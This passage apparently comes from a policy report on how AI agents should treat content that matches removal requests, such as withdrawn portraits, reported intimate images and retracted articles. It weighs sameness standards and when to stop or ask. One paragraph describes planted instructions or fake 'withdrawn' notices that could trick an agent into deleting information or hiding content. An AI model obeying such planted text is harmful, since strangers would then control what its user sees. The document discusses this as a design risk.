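Published sources on platform disputes support parts of this argument. In *Athos v. YouTube*, a rightsholder argued unsuccessfully that its takedown notices also obliged YouTube to find other identical copies, as Eric Goldman's blog reports in *Copyright Takedown Notices Don't Require Services to Find and Remove Other Identical Copies*. The court noted the lack of evidence that YouTube's matching tools could "perform a legal analysis" of a match. Meta also follows a narrow rule when it applies decisions of the Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation, to other content. In *AI-Generated Video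 of Female Campaigner* (2026), Meta promises to act on other content that is "identical and in the same context" when it can. The premise about unnoticed omissions and the step from platforms to agents are inferences not found in either source.

One objection is that strict matching doesn't protect anyone from a bad list. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) concerns a political cartoon that Meta had wrongly added to a match list. Meta's system then removed other people's posts that matched it, and 210 of the 215 people who appealed succeeded. In its comment on the case, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2022) explained that this kind of matching compares new posts with content that somebody has already judged to break the rules. The first judgment therefore carries over to every later match. If the posts were plain copies of the cartoon, even the strictest matcher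 would have removed them.

A strict standard keeps a bad entry in the list from spreading to parodies and to screenshots with comments on them. This is a more modest argument for strictness, because the standard limits the errors that matching adds but doesn't correct those already in the list.

The recommended standard includes copies that a person couldn't tell apart, because a byte-for-byte rule would miss recompressed ones. This makes the standard somewhat less predictable, and predictability was one reason to prefer a strict rule. Anyone can verify that two files are identical, but whether two pictures are indistinguishable depends on the viewer and the size of the screen.

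The woman in the photograph has a more personal objection. She would have to find and report the crop and the screenshot herself. The defender might reply that requiring a separate report for each altered copy means a person decides on every suppression. That reply has some force for an ordinary portrait, but much less for an intimate picture that she has to look at again with each search.

### The case for a broad standard

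The opposite argument starts from the purpose of a removal:

1. People ask for removals to stop a harm or withdraw a work, not to get rid of one particular file.
2. A slightly changed copy does the same harm.
3. If slight changes defeat a removal, people who want the material to stay online will make them.
4. The agent should therefore treat altered copies as the removed work, and should include new versions when the harm lies in what they show.

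Several published positions tend to support this view, although none is about agents. The European ruling on "equivalent" posts partly accepts the first three premises, and Athos wanted one notice to cover every identical copy. In a case about an AI-made intimate video, the Oversight Board found that AI-generated impersonation is non-consensual by default. Under that finding, what the video shows matters more than whether it was copied from an earlier one.

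The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *How We Are Failing Children* argues that decisions about removing pictures of victimized children should rest on the child's dignity, privacy and best interests, and not only on criminal law. This is an argument for removing more kinds of pictures, not for matching each one more loosely, though either could lead to the removal of a lawful picture from the same series as an illegal one.

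The second premise is the weak one, because slight changes add up. Suppose an editor trims 1% of the area from the festival photograph, and everyone agrees that it is still the same photograph. After 300 such trims,

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

of the picture remains, and that might be a patch of sky. If no single trim can turn the photograph into something else, the patch of sky is still the removed photograph. Philosophers know this kind of argument as the paradox of the heap.

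A supporter can reply that the agent should always compare copies with the original and set a cutoff, as a speed limit does. This works, but the premise can't justify the cutoff, because a copy just outside it does nearly the same harm as one just inside.

A copy can also do more or less harm than the original because of what surrounds it. In the Oversight Board's *Video after Nigeria church attack* (2022), an Instagram user posted footage of bodies on the floor of a church where attackers had killed at least 40 people. The video matched one of Meta's lists and was sent to a classifier, which put a warning screen over it. Three days after the attack, Meta added a nearly identical video to a second list, whose matches it removes immediately, and the post was taken down as a result.

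By then the user had added a caption that called the attack sad but included hashtags about guns and a shooting game. When the Oversight Board took up the case, Meta decided that the listed video had broken no rule and deleted the entry, but it still refused to restore the post, this time because of the hashtags. A majority of the Board wanted the video restored behind a warning screen, while a minority thought the hashtags appeared sadistic. By the end, everyone agreed that the footage itself could stay online, but they disagreed about the caption, which a video fingerprint doesn't include.

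A "same substance" standard could also suppress discussion of the removal. A news report about the woman's struggle to get her photograph removed might describe the photograph, and so might a page that helps other people in her position. An agent that treated every description as a copy would suppress both along with the picture.

Supporters of the broad standard could limit it to removals where context hardly matters, such as removals of CSAM. That limit is sensible, but it means that the right standard depends on why the content was removed.

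### The case for varying the standard

An advocate of a variable standard would build on that concession:

1. Removals object to different things, such as the existence of a picture, a lack of consent or payment, a false statement, or an error that the author has since corrected.
2. A good standard of sameness follows whatever the removal objected to.
3. Viewing, summarizing, storing, linking and reposting add different amounts to the harm.
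4. How close a copy must be, and what the agent should do about it, should therefore depend on both the ground and the act.

Web archives have long worked this way. The Archive Policy Special Interest Group's *Recommendations for Managing Removal Requests And Preserving Archival Integrity* (2002) gives a different response for each kind of request. It advises archivists to let owners of private websites remove their own pages, comply with copyright requests that appear valid, and generally refuse requests that object to controversial opinions. It recommends handling corrections and disputes over versions case by case, which suggests that the group had no general answer to the problem of the corrected essay.

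Archives also vary how they handle takedowns. The Digital Library Federation's *Takedown Policy Template* offers both removal and de-indexing. The University of Calgary takes withdrawn sites out of public view but keeps them in the underlying archive, so it can reverse a mistake.

The closest published proposal for varying the standard by act concerns permissions. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical novelist, Alice, whose AI agent sets terms for each use of her work. It might allow non-commercial text mining for free and charge ten cents for commercial use. Other people's agents would ask hers before putting a paragraph in a summary or a training dataset. Alice sets these terms in advance, whereas a removal usually comes after copies have spread. None of these sources proposes combining ground and act in one standard for removals; this report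 infers that from the practices they describe.

Applied to the agent's five acts, the argument leads to roughly these responses:

| Act | What it adds | Ordinary portrait its subject withdrew | Intimate picture its subject reported | Retracted article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View | One more viewer | Usually carry on | Don't display it | Show the retraction notice with it |
| Summarize | New text that may repeat private or false details | Cover the page without describing her | Leave the picture out | Begin with the retraction |
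| Store | A copy that may outlast the page | Keep it only if the task requires it | Don't keep it | Keep it with a note of its status |
| Link | An easier way to an existing copy | Usually carry on | Don't link | Link to the notice as well |
| Repost | Another public copy | Ask first | Don't repost | Repost only with the notice, and with permission if needed |

The acts are less separate in practice than in the table. Chen and colleagues asked AI search services about a page from one account and then from another. In every completed trial through the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the service answered the second account from a stored copy, without a new request to the page's server. So when one user's agent "views" a page, the company may also store it and use it to answer other people's questions. The user didn't choose that and probably doesn't know about it. The test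 pages contained only text, so the results don't show whether the services reuse pictures in the same way.

#### Who decides the ground, and can an agent know it?

The person, court or platform behind a removal decides the grounds for it, and the agent has to find out what they were. Even a platform with all the records can be unsure. The user who reported the explicit AI-made image called it pornography, but Meta eventually removed it under its rule against bullying and harassment. In the Nigerian case, Meta first acted on the grounds of graphic violence and later added bullying and praise of a terrorist attack.

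Consent is particularly hard to establish because the evidence lies outside the image. According to the Oversight Board, Meta looks for a report from the person depicted, a caption that suggests revenge, or a report from the police, the media or a survivors' representative. Meta said it had no indication that the woman in the AI-made video was real, because she hadn't reported it. An agent that finds such a video on an unfamiliar site will often know even less than Meta did.

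An agent can sometimes infer why something was removed from which list it matches. A match with StopNCII means that somebody reported an intimate picture, though the hash may be unverified. The Berkeley recommendations also suggest checking whether the original page is still online. An agent could do that if it knew the address, but it wouldn't learn why a missing page was gone. In *How do I request to remove something from archive.org?*, the Internet Archive asks people for the addresses, the dates they want excluded and the period when they controlled the site. It has a separate route for intimate images. An archive can ask for these details because the requester has written to it, but an agent that finds a stray copy has nobody to ask.

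A notice on the page might help, but anyone can write one. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), a paper about deleting information from a language model's memory, considers giving the model a deletion tool, but warns that attackers could plant instructions that trick the model into removing information. Similarly, a rival photographer could put "the subject has withdrawn this picture" beside the woman's portrait. An agent that believed every such notice would let strangers control what its user sees.

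The most serious objection to a variable standard is that in practice it may work like a fixed strict or broad one, while being more complicated to describe. If the agent seldom knows why an item was removed, it needs a default for unexplained removals, and that default will decide most cases.

An agent always knows what it is about to do, so it can be relaxed about viewing a possible match and careful about reposting one, even if it knows nothing about the removal. Varying the standard by act is therefore workable now, while varying it by the reason for removal often isn't. It doesn't work well when viewing is itself the harm, as with intimate pictures, because the agent then depends on a list that reveals the reason for removal. Two agents could also treat the same picture differently, although a developer could reduce the confusion by publishing its rules, as archives do.

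### When to stop and when to ask

A match can stop the agent, prompt it to look for more information, or lead it to ask its user. An ordinary comparison of costs helps to separate these. Let p be the chance that the match is correct and that the removal covers what the agent is about to do. Let H be the harm of going ahead when it does, and S the harm of stopping when it doesn't. On average, stopping is better than going ahead if

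pH > (1 − p)S.

In the earlier example of portraits checked against a long list, about 13% of matches were correct at the stricter threshold. Even if the removal covered all of those correct matches, stopping would be better only if H were more than 6.7 times S. H would easily be that large for reposting an intimate picture, but probably not for showing one user an ordinary portrait. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but one threshold can't suit every act, because a 13% chance that a match is correct may be enough to justify stopping a public post and far too low to justify stopping a private search.

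Asking takes the user's attention. If the user always answered correctly, asking would be better than either alternative whenever that burden was smaller than both pH and (1 − p)S. But real users make mistakes. At 13% precision, about seven in eight questions would concern false matches, and a user who had dismissed the first few might approve the next without looking.

The agent can often check a source itself before it asks the user. It can look for a current version of the essay on the author's site, or look up a scientific article on the journal's page. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* raises the possibility that agent-based approaches could find retraction information that a simple question to a model misses. These checks take little effort and resolve doubts that a user couldn't resolve from memory.

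An agent can also pause while the facts are unclear. The Rockefeller Archive Center's *Takedown Policy* provides for temporarily removing material from public view while staff review a request that raises a rights issue. An agent could finish the slide show without the disputed portrait and add it later if the match proves wrong. The Internet Archive's *TCO Transparency Reports* describe human review alongside hash matching for illegal and violent extremist material. Meta's practice is faster and riskier. After a 2024 attack in Moscow, according to the Oversight Board, Meta listed one video of the attack and its system then automatically removed two matching posts.

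An agent shouldn't ask its user about suspected CSAM or a reported intimate picture. In those cases, the agent shouldn't display, keep or share the picture if there is a credible match, even if this means some wrong refusals.

Questions are most useful before steps that are hard to undo. Once the agent has posted the portrait publicly, other people can copy it within minutes, so asking first is worth the interruption. The same applies before the agent deletes a file from the user's own storage because it matched a list. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* suggests that all deletion requests may need the user's confirmation, and the possibility of a false match is another reason to ask for it.
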